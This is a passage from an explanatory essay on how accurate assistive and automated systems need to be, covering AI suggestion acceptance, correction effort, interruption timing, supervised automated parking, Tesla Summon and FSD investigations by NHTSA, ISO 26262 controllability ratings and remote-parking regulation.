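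Kocielnik and colleagues also tested whether they could prepare people for an imperfect program. Before the task, some participants saw a gauge showing that the program was 50% accurate, some saw examples of how it classified sentences, and some got a slider for choosing between more and fewer detections. Average acceptance of the version that avoided false alarms was 4.56 without preparation and 5.23 with one of these three kinds. Preparation made no significant difference to acceptance of the other version, which people already liked.

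The slider had the clearest effect, even though moving it apparently didn't change what the program did, because the researchers assigned people to a version at random. Preparation made no significant difference to how quickly or accurately people handled their email. Telling people what to expect can reduce disappointment, but a company could use the same technique to get people to accept a program that doesn't help them.

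### Making errors cheap

A designer can lower the required accuracy by making errors easier to correct. In the form-field example, cutting the correction time from 2 seconds to 1 lowers the break-even accuracy from 60% to 55%.

A preview lets people find an error before it takes effect. Kuo, Sergeyuk and colleagues (*Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, 2026) built a coding assistant that offers unrequested advice on code quality, and first tried it with seven professional developers. The developers trusted changes more when they could inspect them first, and they preferred several small changes to one large one. One said that accepting everything at once felt "too risky". This is evidence of what developers prefer, but it doesn't show that they caught more errors.

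The same developers found it intrusive when the assistant opened its chat panel by itself, so the researchers had it show a small notice that people could open or dismiss. Even a small notice takes some effort, and in the later field study one developer complained that suggestions weren't always necessary and that dismissing the dialog was annoying.

Undo helps after an error has taken effect, but the user still has to do some work to recover. Another developer in the study found that the assistant's changes "messed up the code file", so they copied the useful parts, undid the changes and pasted the parts back where they belonged. A system can sometimes save people this work by correcting itself. *Pro²Assist* (2026) tested an assistant that monitors what people are doing and gives them step-by-step instructions. It predicted that one participant was reaching for banana slices, then corrected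 itself when they picked up the cinnamon next to them. Participants could resolve such errors quickly, but the assistant was only giving instructions. Correcting the prediction a second later wouldn't have been enough if the assistant had already acted on it, for example by ordering bananas.

Partial help, such as LookOut's week view, leaves less to undo, but it can be too little to be useful. *HALO* (2026) examined 991 offers of help that were well timed but rejected. About 53% of the rejected reminders gave too little help, while 76% of the rejected actions went too far. For about three-quarters of the actions that went too far, another AI model had offered a lighter form of help that was acceptable. For most of the reminders that gave too little help, another model had written an acceptable reminder, so the problem was often what the reminder said.

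A delay before an action takes effect, such as the watch's 60 seconds, gives people time to stop it. But it works only if they notice, and a wearer who has taken the watch off may not. It also holds up every correct action, which could matter a great deal to somebody who has really fallen. A delay is easier to justify for an email that can wait half a minute.

People are also more willing to use an imperfect system if they can adjust it. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human forecaster after seeing both make the same mistake, even when they have seen the algorithm do better overall. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), the same researchers paid people according to their forecasts and let them choose between their own and an algorithm's. People were considerably more likely to choose the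 algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, and they performed better as a result. This preference held even when they could make only very limited changes.

People in these experiments benefited because the algorithm forecast better than they did. If it had been worse, being able to adjust it could have led them to use bad advice. Giving people some control is therefore a good way to get them to use a system that has already proved accurate, but their willingness to use it is weak evidence that it is accurate.

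### Correcting a food diary

In *Toward Low-Burden Image-Based Dietary Assessment Through Human-AI Collaborative Correction*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured the effort of correcting food records. They gave 30 people records containing errors typical of software that identifies meals from photographs, such as an egg recorded as mashed potatoes. Participants corrected five records by hand, searching a food database and editing the entries in the app MyFitnessPal. They corrected another five by telling an AI system what was wrong, either by typing, speaking or choosing from its suggestions. The system then rewrote the record for them to check.

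| | By hand | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Workload, from 0 to 100 (median) | 55.0 | 35.8 |
| Time for five records (mean) | 318 seconds | 251 seconds |
| Clicks for five records (mean) | 44 | 21 |
| Average error in energy | 103 kcal | 72 kcal |

Participants clicked about half as often but took only about a fifth less time, perhaps because they still had to describe the change, wait for the new record and check it. Checking matters because a rewritten record can contain changes that the user didn't request. For example, changing whole milk to almond milk also changes the calories and may change the portion. The app lets users compare the new record with the old one.

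The study provides little evidence about whether people would notice the errors, because participants received a card listing the correct ingredients and preparation and had to judge only the portion size. Everyone also used the manual method first, so practice may explain some of the improvement. The two methods used different food databases and software, which makes the difference in energy error especially hard to interpret.

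With those limits, the study supports letting people correct an AI system by saying what is wrong. This lowers the correction cost in the break-even formula but doesn't change the catch rate. An easier way to add cooking oil doesn't help someone who hasn't noticed that the software left it out.

### When people accept an interruption

People are more receptive to unrequested help when they have just finished something. In the five-day field study by Kuo and colleagues, 15 developers received suggestions during their normal work. They opened 52% of the 155 suggestions that appeared after they committed code (saved a finished set of changes). Of the 39 suggestions that appeared after they rejected an AI edit, they opened only 31% and actively dismissed 62%. One developer compared these suggestions to advertising.

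Timing probably explains some of this gap, but the suggestions also had different content. The assistant offered to review finished work after a commit, but offered more help after a rejected edit. An experiment would have to offer the same suggestion at both moments to separate the effects of timing and content.

*Sensing What Surveys Miss* (2026) came closer to this. Over two weeks, its 18 users were three times as likely to accept identical suggestions at moments they considered appropriate. But people may call a moment appropriate because they liked the suggestion, so the figure could overstate the effect of timing.

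The same reminder can fail at one moment and succeed at another. *FocusBuddy* (2026) tested a virtual pet on a water bottle that prompts desk workers to drink and move. Eight of the 20 participants complained about prompts that arrived while they were concentrating. One ignored two prompts while working on a hard problem, then acted on a third that came just after they had solved it. A log of responses would record two rejections and one acceptance, although the participant was willing to take a break all along.

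These results fit earlier research, summarized in *Designing for the Moment* (2026), which found that interruptions make tasks harder to resume but feel less disruptive at natural breaks. In the appointment example, waiting for a break could lower the threshold for acting without asking from 67% to 33%.

Waiting can also make urgent information useless, as when a warning about a changed departure gate arrives after the flight has left. In the *Pro²Assist* study, an experienced participant found it unhelpful to wait for instructions on a short, simple step, because they were ready to do it before the instructions came.

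An assistant can also interrupt before the user knows enough to answer. *Proactive Agent Research Environment* (2026) tested assistants on users simulated by AI models. Some assistants proposed a meeting when the user had seen only the first few words of an email notification, so the user had to read the email before deciding. In 62% to 80% of cases, the simulation reached its limit of ten turns while the user was still gathering information. Real people may behave differently, but waiting until the user has had time to read, as LookOut does, would avoid this mistake.

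Students seem to weigh the same benefits and drawbacks. *Help Me, But Don't Track Me* (2026) surveyed students about AI tutors that step in without a request. Students were more willing to accept the help if they expected it to adapt to their learning, and less willing if they expected it to be annoying. The survey measured opinions, so it can't show how the students would respond in the middle of a difficult exercise.

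### Signs that an assistant is failing

Users who switch a feature off are the clearest sign of failure, but a company can overlook them if it measures only how often people accept suggestions. If half of the users accept 60% of suggestions and the other half accept 10%, the average is 35%. If everyone in the second group then switches the feature off, the acceptance rate rises to 60% even though the assistant hasn't improved. The company should therefore count how many users switch the feature off, as well as tracking how the remaining users respond.

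A high acceptance rate can also mean that people have stopped reading. Someone who has answered yes to 50 reasonable questions may answer the next one out of habit, which is a form of automation bias. One way to check is to compare how long people take to answer with how long the question takes to read, but a better test is to plant errors and see whether people catch them.

The developers in Kuo and colleagues' study took an average of 45 seconds to accept or copy code from a suggestion they hadn't requested, compared with 101 seconds when they had asked for help. The researchers take this as a sign that well-timed suggestions are easier to understand. But the developers may also have been faster because they checked unrequested suggestions less carefully, or because they asked for help mostly with harder problems. Only 27% of them rated the suggestions as reliable, so the quality of the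 code they accepted quickly would be worth checking.

Repeated undoing is more informative because the user's next action can show which guess was wrong. If someone deletes an appointment and immediately creates one for another day, LookOut probably guessed the goal correctly and the date wrongly. If they delete it and do nothing more, they probably didn't want an appointment. If they dismiss the form but schedule the same meeting an hour later, the offer probably came too early. A higher threshold would reduce unwanted appointments, but the remedy for wrong dates is better date recognition or showing the week, and the remedy for early offers is a longer wait.

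## Automated parking with a driver watching

A driver supervising automated parking may have less than two seconds to stop the car before it hits something. Their options in that time depend on which part of the manoeuvre goes wrong.

### From finding a space to stopping

The driver switches on the parking system and drives slowly past the parked cars while the system looks for a large enough gap. Fogle, Arquette and Forkenbrock (2021), in *Active Park Assist Draft Test Procedure Validation*, tested how well three cars did this and the steps that follow. They ran the track tests for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. The cars, a 2017 BMW, a 2017 Tesla and a 2018 Cadillac, all had cameras and ultrasonic sensors, which measure distance from the echo of a sound pulse.

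In 19 of the 185 trials, the car failed to detect the empty space. The driver can see the space too, so they can easily catch this error and park by hand. They can also refuse a space that belongs to someone else, because the car doesn't start parking until they tell it to.

The system then plans a path into the space. Zhang notes in *Automation Anxiety* that parking systems move more slowly than drivers expect and park in a different style, which makes it hard to tell an unfamiliar path from a bad one. A bad path often only wastes time. In one trial, the Cadillac gave up on a space after several attempts. The Tesla took more than 50 seconds each time it backed into a perpendicular space (one at right angles to the road).

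Once the car is moving, the driver can intervene by turning the wheel or pressing a pedal, but the car may not respond as they expect. All three cars stopped when the driver turned the wheel. When the driver pressed the accelerator, the BMW stopped, the Tesla sped up and handed back control, and the Cadillac ignored the pedal. Braking stopped all three cars but ended the manoeuvre only in the Tesla. The BMW and the Cadillac suspended it, so the driver did not have full control after braking.

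Failing to detect an obstacle is the most dangerous error. Fogle and colleagues pulled an adult-sized mannequin into the parking space at 3.5 mph, starting within a second of the car beginning to reverse. The cars avoided the mannequin in 20 of the 24 valid trials in which they found the space. All four contacts happened when the mannequin entered a parallel space near the front. The Cadillac hit it in all three of its trials of this kind. The BMW touched its hand in one of five and came within 2 cm of it in two others. A driver looking over their shoulder as the car reverses is badly placed to see someone step in at the front.

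Zhang warns that parking systems don't detect children, pedestrians, cyclists, animals or moving objects. The warning is too broad for these three cars, but a driver is safer assuming it is true. The track tests measured what the cars did by themselves, so they don't show how often a driver would have braked in time.

Finally, the car has to stop in the right position. When the mannequin was in a perpendicular space, the BMW and the Tesla parked in front of it with their front ends well out in the lane. The driver can see this at once and has time to correct it, unless another car is coming.

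### How far the car moves before the driver brakes

If a driver takes one second to react, a car moving at 3.5 mph, an ordinary walking pace, travels 1.56 metres before the driver touches the brake. If the brakes then slow the car by 5 metres per second every second (an assumed figure for firm braking), it travels another 0.24 metres before stopping, for a total of 1.8 metres. If somebody is walking straight towards the car at the same speed, the gap between them shrinks by about 3.1 metres during the driver's reaction time.

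This leaves too little time to wait and see whether the car will brake by itself. Suppose the car normally stops at a distance $g$ from an obstacle, and the driver starts to react at the moment when it should have started braking. If the driver then brakes as hard as the system would have done, the car stops later by the distance it covers during the reaction. With speed $v$ and reaction time $t$, the driver avoids a collision only if

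$$v\,t < g$$

In another track test, a vehicle blocked the way into the space. On average, the BMW abandoned the manoeuvre about 27 cm from the vehicle and the Cadillac about 16 cm from it. If a driver takes one second to react, a 27 cm gap leaves time to wait and see whether the system acts only if the car is moving at less than 1 km/h. For a 16 cm gap, the limit is about 0.6 km/h.

At walking pace, the driver has to brake while the car still seems to be behaving normally, so they will interrupt some manoeuvres that would have ended well. Many of these interruptions are probably worth accepting under Horvitz's threshold. If a needless stop wastes 10 seconds and a scraped bumper takes 10 hours to sort out (both invented figures), braking is worthwhile whenever the chance of a scrape is more than about 1 in 3,600. The threshold would be far lower if the car might hit a pedestrian.

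### Watching from the seat, from outside or not at all

Some cars can park with the driver standing outside, and a few systems need nobody nearby. The table compares these arrangements.

| | Driver in the seat | User outside with a phone | Nobody watching |
|---|---|---|---|
| View | Windows, mirrors and camera displays | The side of the car they can see, plus any images in the app | None |
| Way to stop the car | Brake pedal | Typically by releasing a button in the app | None |
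| Main limit on supervision | Reaction time | Reaction time, connection delay and hidden obstacles | The system must catch its own errors |

Someone outside the car can sometimes see obstacles that the driver can't, such as a low post beside the rear wheel. But a person at the front of the car may not see what is behind it, and the phone's signal takes time to reach the car. At walking pace, a delay of half a second would add 0.78 metres to the stopping distance.

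Having to hold a button down protects against some lapses, because the car stops if the user drops the phone. It doesn't help when the user keeps pressing while looking elsewhere.

With nobody watching, the catch rate is zero, but the benefit is much larger because the owner can walk away instead of supervising. Although the effort of checking drops out of the break-even formula, the accuracy required may still rise because nobody is there to stop a collision.

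### How parking systems compare with drivers

The American motoring organisation AAA ran the best-known comparison in 2015. Four drivers parked on a closed course with and without self-parking systems (AAA, *Self-Parking Technology*). The drivers were AAA engineers (Autoblog, *Drivers are better off letting cars park themselves*, 2015) and had a back-up camera when parking by hand (Insurance Journal, 2015). With the systems, they hit the curb 81% less often, used 47% fewer manoeuvres, parked 10% faster and finished 37% closer to the curb.

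Automated systems can park too close to the curb. AAA recommends leaving 6 to 8 inches, but FleetOwner's *Kicked to the curb* reports that some systems left as little as half an inch, which could damage the wheels and tyres. The test used four engineers on a closed course, so it can't show how ordinary drivers would handle a system's mistakes in a busy street. It covered five 2015 models and is now mainly of historical interest.

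Automated parking saves little time when the driver has to watch the whole manoeuvre. Suppose parking by hand takes 40 seconds and the system takes 36, in line with AAA's 10%. The driver then spends 36 seconds watching to avoid 40 seconds of parking, so the system must be right at least 90% of the time to break even, even if correcting errors takes no extra time. A system slower than the driver can't save time, so its advantage has to come from fewer scrapes, less effort or parking in a gap the driver wouldn't attempt. AAA found that some systems could use spaces only four feet longer than the car, which its test drivers wouldn't have tried.

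Later tests were less favorable to automated parking in perpendicular spaces. In *Trust in Automated Parking Systems*, de Visser, Phillips and colleagues had people park a Tesla Model X both by hand and with its Autopark feature. Autopark was less efficient than the drivers in perpendicular spaces. People trusted it more for parallel parking, and owners of cars with similar features also reported using them more for that. The researchers concluded that automated parking is prone to error but that drivers' trust matches how well it works.

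Fogle and colleagues' results show how much a system's score depends on the criteria. The BMW met every criterion in 38 of its 65 trials, the Tesla in 32 of 55 and the Cadillac in 25 of 65. The BMW failed all ten of the basic parking trials. It stopped 14 to 15 inches from the rear line in perpendicular spaces, where the limit was 12, and about two feet from the edge line in parallel spaces. Although each counts as one failed trial, a driver might not care about the extra two or three inches but would certainly care that the Cadillac hit the mannequin.

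### What it means when a driver intervenes

*Measurement of Trust in Automation*, a review of research methods, treats a driver's intervention during automated parking as a sign of distrust. According to Zhang, *Trust and Distrust of Automated Parking in a Tesla Model X* (Tenhundfeld, de Visser and colleagues, 2020) found high initial distrust among people who use partly automated features with little knowledge of how they work.

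An intervention rate doesn't show whether drivers were right to intervene. Suppose drivers stop the car in 30 of 100 manoeuvres, and the car would have hit something in 5 of those 30 and in 1 of the other 70. The intervention rate is 30%, the catch rate is 5 out of 6, and drivers needlessly stopped about 27% of the manoeuvres that would have ended well. If they later stop the car in only 10 of 100 manoeuvres, their trust has increased, but their supervision may have become better or worse. To find out, researchers would have to judge what the car would have done if the driver hadn't stopped it, which is difficult because the stop prevents anyone from seeing it.

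New users may intervene because they don't understand the system. *Park4U Mate* (2021) describes a study in which 12 first-time users tried a 2016 car's parking system before receiving any instruction. They had trouble finding a space, choosing one and carrying out the manoeuvre, and they found it very frustrating to work out how to switch the system on. Tesla's manual page *Autopark* makes drivers responsible for learning the feature's limitations, but people may not yet know them in their first week with a car.

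Experienced users may instead trust the system too much. In *Trust in Autonomous Vehicles*, Dikmen and Burns (2017) surveyed Tesla owners and found that their trust in the Autopilot and Summon features increased over time, regardless of their experience. If trust grows while the error rate stays the same, drivers may watch less closely, as people did in the laboratory monitoring experiments. The trust that de Visser and colleagues measured could be too high a year later, even if it was about right at first.

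### Tesla's Actually Smart Summon

Tesla's Actually Smart Summon drives an empty car a short distance through a parking lot or across private property while the user supervises through a phone app. Tesla describes it as a Level 2 system. NHTSA began investigating it on January 6, 2025. NHTSA's *Crash incidents during Actually Smart Summon sessions* (2025) lists as initial evidence one complaint and at least three media reports of cars hitting posts or parked vehicles. NHTSA had also received 12 complaints about similar crashes with the previous version, Smart Summon.

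Releasing the app's button stops the car, but in several alleged crashes the user had too little time to react. NHTSA said it would examine the car's top speed, the user's line of sight, and connection delays that make the car take longer to stop. It estimated that 2,585,000 vehicles had the feature, including Model S cars dating back to 2016.

NHTSA's *Actually Smart Summon sessions resulting in low-speed impacts* (2026) counted 159 incidents, 97 of them crashes, by the time the agency closed the case on April 3, 2026. No injuries or deaths were reported. Nearly all the crashes caused minor property damage, and none set off an airbag or required a tow. The cars most often hit parking gates, neighbouring parked cars and short bollards.

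Most incidents happened early in a session, for example when the car reversed close to an obstacle or curb. The app didn't show users everything around the car, which made it harder to tell when the car was about to hit something. Asking them to pay more attention would have had limited value, because they couldn't react to obstacles they couldn't see.

In two crashes in snowy parking lots, snow partly or fully covered the forward-facing cameras, the system didn't detect the blockage, and the cars hit parked vehicles. The app showed the obstructed view, but neither user stopped the car. In another case, a car failed to yield to a gate arm across a garage exit, and the user didn't stop it either. NHTSA doesn't say whether these users were looking at the screen, so they may have missed the problem, misunderstood it or reacted too late.

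These three cases can't provide a catch rate. A user who noticed the snow and released the button would have had no crash to report, so the record omits most successful interventions. Tesla might be able to estimate the rate from its logs by checking how often users stopped the car in sessions with a blocked camera.

Tesla released six software updates during the investigation. Two on January 15, 2025 improved the detection of blocked cameras, and two more later that month reduced missed blockages due to snow or condensation. An update on February 6 improved the car's response to moving gates, and one on November 20 added a second neural network to detect objects. As NHTSA describes them, all six made the system better at detecting problems, but none gave the user a fuller view. Users therefore have fewer errors to catch, but they may not catch a larger share of them.

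NHTSA says that out of "millions" of sessions, "a fraction of 1%" led to an incident. Some press reports, including *Tesla 'Actually Smart Summon' Crash Investigation Closed*, changed this to 1%. If there were 2 million sessions, the smallest number that "millions" could mean, 1% would be 20,000 incidents. NHTSA counted 159, which would be about 0.008%, or one in 12,600 sessions.

On the same assumption, there was one known crash in about 20,600 sessions. If each session saves the user 10 seconds and a crash takes 10 hours to sort out (invented figures again), the feature breaks even at one crash in 3,600 sessions, so it would be worth using even if owners had reported only one in five crashes. This calculation leaves out the owner of the neighbouring car, who has to deal with the damage and gains nothing from the feature.

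NHTSA closed the case because incidents were rare and minor. It said the closure was not a finding that no safety defect exists, and that it may act again if circumstances warrant. Reuters' *US regulator ends probe into Tesla's actually smart summon feature* (2026) also reported the low speeds and minor damage. The closing document gives no figures for the car's top speed or for connection delays, so it doesn't establish how much time users have to react.

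### What a record without injuries can show

A feature can have a real risk of injury and still go through many uses without hurting anybody. Let $p$ be the chance of an injury in one use. If uses are independent, the chance of no injuries in $N$ uses is

$$(1-p)^N \approx e^{-pN}$$

This falls to 5% when $pN$ is about 3, so the 95% upper limit on $p$ after an injury-free record is about $3/N$. The same rule gave the number of error-free drafts someone must see before they can safely stop checking.

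If Summon had 2 million sessions without an injury, the upper limit on its injury rate would be 1.5 per million sessions, or one in about 667,000. At that rate, there would be about 200 injuries a year if all 2,585,000 cars used the feature once a week. The true rate could be far lower, but this record wouldn't be enough to show that.

The rule also assumes that someone reports every injury. If only half are reported, the upper limit doubles to $6/N$. Tesla and NHTSA might never learn of a bruised shin in a private driveway. When NHTSA opened its investigation, Tesla had reported no Summon crashes under the federal crash-reporting order, but the order covers only crashes on publicly accessible roads.

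As a second check, none of the 97 crashes injured anyone, which puts the upper limit on the share of crashes that cause injury at about 3%. Incomplete reporting probably matters less here, because people are more likely to report a crash that hurt somebody than one that scratched a bumper. But these crashes involved gates, bollards and parked cars, so they are weak evidence of what would happen if a car failed to detect a child.

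Software updates make the record harder to apply to the current version. Sessions from before an update count fully only if the update made the car no more dangerous, and 2 million sessions spread over seven versions may include few with the latest one. Even with perfect records, comparing automated with manual parking would require the injury rate of drivers doing the same manoeuvres by hand.

### How engineers allow for the driver

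Car engineers give the driver explicit credit for preventing harm. They do this through ISO 26262, which NHTSA describes as the industry's voluntary standard for functional safety. For each hazard, engineers rate how badly it could injure someone, how often the car is in a situation where it could happen, and how easily the people involved could avoid the harm. The last rating is controllability:

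| Class | Share of drivers or other road users who can avoid the harm |
|---|---|
| C0 | Generally everyone |
| C1 | 99% or more |
| C2 | 90% to 99% |
| C3 | Less than 90% |

The three ratings together set how strict the development process must be, from ordinary quality management through levels A to D. A fault that could kill someone and could occur in an everyday situation requires level D, the strictest, if it is in class C3, level C if it is in class C2, and level B if it is in class C1. Rating drivers as better able to cope therefore lowers the standard's requirements for the equipment.

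European carmakers and researchers worked out how to test this ability in the RESPONSE projects, which ran from 1998 to 2008. According to L3Pilot's *Code of Practice for the Development of Automated Driving Functions* (2022), technical limits and liability questions had delayed the introduction of driver assistance. The projects produced RESPONSE 3's *Code of Practice for the Design and Evaluation of ADAS* (2009), which proposes methods for evaluating the controllability of advanced driver assistance systems (ADAS).

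In the usual test, 20 drivers each face the failure, and all 20 must cope for the system to pass. If only 85% of drivers could cope, all 20 would do so about 4% of the time ($0.85^{20}$). A pass is therefore good evidence that at least 85% can cope. This matches the $3/N$ rule, which puts the share who can't cope at no more than 3/20, or 15%.

But 85% is below the 90% that class C2 requires. If exactly 90% of drivers could cope, all 20 drivers in a test would still pass 12% of the time. Showing 90% with the usual confidence takes 29 drivers without a failure, and showing the 99% required for class C1 takes 299. Engineers therefore also need other evidence, such as experience with similar systems, to justify the higher classes.

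Systems that are good enough will also often fail the test. If 95% of drivers can cope with a system, all 20 will succeed only 36% of the time. A company could get around this by repeating the test until it passes, but then a system that only 85% of drivers can handle would eventually pass too.

Drivers in a test are probably more alert than usual, a more basic weakness that a larger sample wouldn't fix. Someone whose car has parked itself successfully 200 times may be looking at their phone when the system first fails. A more realistic test would let people use it for several weeks before the failure, then measure how far the car travelled before they stopped it.

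ISO 26262 also covers only malfunctions, such as a broken sensor. A car that hits a bollard because its working sensors aren't good enough hasn't malfunctioned in this sense. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards from inadequate performance or an inadequate specification (ISO, 2022). Many of the Summon crashes seem to involve such hazards.

### Rules for remote and unsupervised parking

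UN Regulation 79, which covers steering, requires a person who parks a car by remote control to stay within 6 metres of it. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R79* summarises a proposal to raise this limit to 15 metres. Radio signals measure distance imprecisely, so manufacturers have to leave a safety margin that reduces the usable range to 2 or 3 metres. According to the proposal, a longer range would reduce blind areas because the user could choose a better place to stand. According to a later version, also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the United States, Canada and China set no maximum, and longer-range systems have been in use for several years without negative feedback.

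The argument about blind areas is reasonable if the user moves to see better, but a longer range also lets people supervise from farther away than they should. A lack of negative feedback is weak evidence for the same reasons that an injury-free record is. A rule requiring a clear view of the car's path would address the danger more directly than a distance limit, though a car can measure its distance to a phone more easily than it can tell what the user sees.

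The UN has already adjusted the limit for vehicles with trailers. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R79* (2024) explains that 6 metres from the towing vehicle was too short for a driver standing behind the trailer. In September 2025, associations of carmakers and suppliers proposed letting the user slow the manoeuvre or stop it before the system would, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R79* (2025). For systems that follow the driver's position and movement, GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R79* (2026) records a new requirement that the driver be able to switch the system off with a simple and obvious action.

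Hong Kong allows remote parking under similar conditions. Its Transport Department requires the system to detect road users and obstacles around the car and to be able to stop immediately. The user must also keep the hand-held device continuously activated.

China has taken a stricter approach, at least according to Carz's *China bans autonomous driving beta tests, remote parking and OTA updates* (2025). The April article reported that the industry ministry would stop approving valet parking, one-touch summoning and remote-controlled parking because it believed they couldn't ensure that the driver was safely engaged. This would rule out both remote parking with a person watching and parking with nobody there.

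Two newer national standards don't settle the matter. Caixin's *China Sets Safety Requirements for Assisted Driving* (2026) describes a standard that takes effect on January 1, 2027 and covers single-lane, multi-lane and navigation-assisted driving, but not parking. A mandatory standard for more highly automated cars, GB 44721–2026, takes effect on July 1, 2027. Internet Info Agency's *China Issues First Mandatory National Standard for L3/L4 Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) and Newsgd's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* both report that it excludes automated parking. The UN proposal also describes China as a market with no maximum range for remote parking, which is hard to reconcile with a complete ban. A manufacturer would need to check the ministry's current approval policy before selling either kind of parking system there.

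## Deciding when imperfect accuracy is unacceptable

An assistive system can be worth using on average and still be unacceptable, because one of its errors may cause a death that nobody had a chance to prevent. Seven questions help to find such cases.

| Question | What to do if the answer is no |
|---|---|
| Can the person see the error? | Require the accuracy the system would need with nobody checking |
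| Is there time to act? | Require the same accuracy, or give people earlier warning |
| Can someone undo the harm? | Set a maximum rate for the harm, whatever the average benefit |
| Does the harm fall only on people who chose the system? | Show that the system leaves everyone else no worse off |
| Is the system about equally accurate for all groups and in all conditions? | Exclude the worst cases or improve accuracy there |
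| Can reviewers keep up with the volume? | Limit how much they receive |
| Does the system warn people when it is working badly? | Keep it out of conditions in which it fails silently |

A single "no" answer usually means the system needs higher accuracy or narrower use. Ruling a system out makes sense when it can do severe, permanent harm that its user can't stop, and nobody can keep it out of the conditions in which it fails. The exception is a system that has already proved safer than what people would do without it.

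### Seeing an error in time to stop it

Omissions are among the hardest errors to notice. *Flow-by-Flow* cites a study of clinical documentation in which language model summaries left something out in 3.45% of cases and made something up in 1.47%. A doctor who reads only the summary may question an invented allergy but has no reason to look for a missing one. To find it, the doctor would have to reread the full notes, which is the work the summary was meant to save.

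Drivers have a similar problem with Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which steers, brakes and changes lanes while the driver watches. They can see the car ahead, but they can't tell whether the software has detected it until the Tesla fails to slow down.

A warning may come too late for the driver to act on it. At 60 mph, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then slows by 7 metres per second every second (both assumed figures) needs about 92 metres to stop. A car still going 60 mph covers that distance in 3.4 seconds. If the warning comes one second before impact, the car will hit before the driver reaches the brake.

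When people can't see an error or can't act in time, the catch rate in the break-even formula should be zero, as with a car that parks itself while nobody is watching.

### Harm that is permanent or falls on other people

Some errors can still be corrected after human checks miss them. *Flow-by-Flow* describes an American case in which a lawyer's filing cited court decisions that didn't exist. Neither the lawyer nor the trial court noticed, and the court issued an order that relied on those decisions. An appeal court later vacated the order.

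A death can't be corrected, so it has no correction time to put into the formula. An analyst can count it as a very large loss instead, but enough small savings will always outweigh it. If a death counts as 10 million lost hours, for example, a system that saves 10 seconds per use would break even at one death in 3.6 billion uses. People often accept small risks like this for themselves, as when they drive somewhere to save time. The trade is harder to justify when the person who dies isn't the one who saves the 10 seconds.

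Only one of the crashes that led to a federal investigation of Tesla's FSD software was fatal. It happened in Rimrock, Arizona, where a Tesla using FSD struck a 71-year-old woman who had got out of her vehicle after a rear-end collision, according to CBT News' *NHTSA probes Tesla's FSD software amid safety concerns*. The Tesla's driver was struggling with sun glare. The woman gained nothing from the software and had no chance to refuse it. For people in her position, FSD is acceptable only if it makes the road no more dangerous than it would be with the driver in full control.

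### Errors that cluster

A system that performs well on average can still be dangerous in some conditions. Suppose drivers cover 1% of their miles in strong glare, but half of a system's crashes happen during those miles (invented figures). The crash rate per mile in glare would be 50 times the average. Someone who drives into the sunrise every morning would face a much higher risk than the published average.

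Errors can also fall mostly on one group of people. *Flow-by-Flow* cites research in which widely used detectors of AI-written text wrongly flagged more than half of the essays by non-native English writers. A school that looked only at its overall false-alarm rate could miss this. If 5% of its students were non-native writers with a false-alarm rate of 60%, and the rate for everyone else was 2%, the overall rate would be only 4.9%. A teacher who reviewed the flags would struggle to correct the errors, because people are also poor at telling whether a person or an AI wrote a text.

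Excluding the worst cases is often better than abandoning the system, but this requires recognising them. The school could stop using the detector on essays by non-native writers. But a car that can't detect when glare has blinded its cameras can't switch itself off or hand over to the driver in time.

### Full Self-Driving in poor visibility

FSD relies entirely on cameras to see the road. When Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021, it added software to detect when the cameras can't see well. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2024 after four reported crashes in poor visibility.

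NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, Tesla's FSD software failed to detect common conditions such as glare, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each of these FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

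On March 18, 2026, NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, which it must carry out before it can seek a recall. KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes* reports that NHTSA was also checking whether six more crashes were related.

NHTSA closed its Summon investigation after counting 97 crashes, far more than the nine in this case. It hasn't published a comparison of the two cases, but the difference in severity explains much of why it treated them differently. If each Summon crash did $3,000 of damage (an invented figure), all 97 would cost $291,000. In recent years, the US Department of Transportation has valued preventing one death at more than $13 million, about 45 times as much.

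The crashes also suggest a fault that could recur whenever the sun is low or the air is dusty. We can't tell from nine crashes how often this happens without knowing how far people drive with FSD in such conditions. But repeated failures of the same warning software are a good reason to examine it without waiting for more crashes.

The known remedy was also less convincing than the updates to Summon. By Tesla's own analysis, an update to the detection software might have affected three of the nine crashes. When NHTSA upgraded the investigation, it didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

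In July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 sets of questions. *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) explains that drivers in nine crashes may not have known that FSD was working poorly or that they had to intervene. One question is about a 2024 update that changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. A driver looking at a passenger might hear a chime but wouldn't notice a yellow message.

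NHTSA also asks what Tesla has done to reduce false detections and needless braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes caused more missed detections. The questions don't show that Tesla chose wrongly, and drivers would probably learn to ignore a chime that sounded whenever the sun was low. But a company that makes a warning quieter or less frequent should measure how many drivers then fail to respond.

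Drivers' expectations matter too. NHTSA asks Tesla to justify 15 public statements, including its claim that "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions". A driver who believes this has less reason to take over in fog, when the cameras are most likely to fall short.

Tesla originally had until August 12 to reply. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline to September 23 for eight of the questions, including those about the individual crashes and the trade-off between false detections and misses. By early December 2026, NHTSA had announced neither a recall nor the end of the investigation.

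If NHTSA's concerns are right, FSD in poor visibility fails almost every test in the table except the one about reviewers. That would justify keeping it out of heavy glare, fog and dust until it can warn drivers early enough, but not necessarily banning it in clear weather. Drivers could help enforce such a limit because they can see fog and glare, but they can't tell how badly the cameras are affected, so the rule would have to require them to take over before any sign of trouble.

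### When reviewers can't keep up

People who review AI output may have enough time for each item at first and then receive more than they can handle. *Flow-by-Flow* gives the example of a review agency that receives three times as many applications because of AI, while better screening halves its error rate. Harmful approvals then rise by half, for example from 20 in 1,000 applications to 30 in 3,000.

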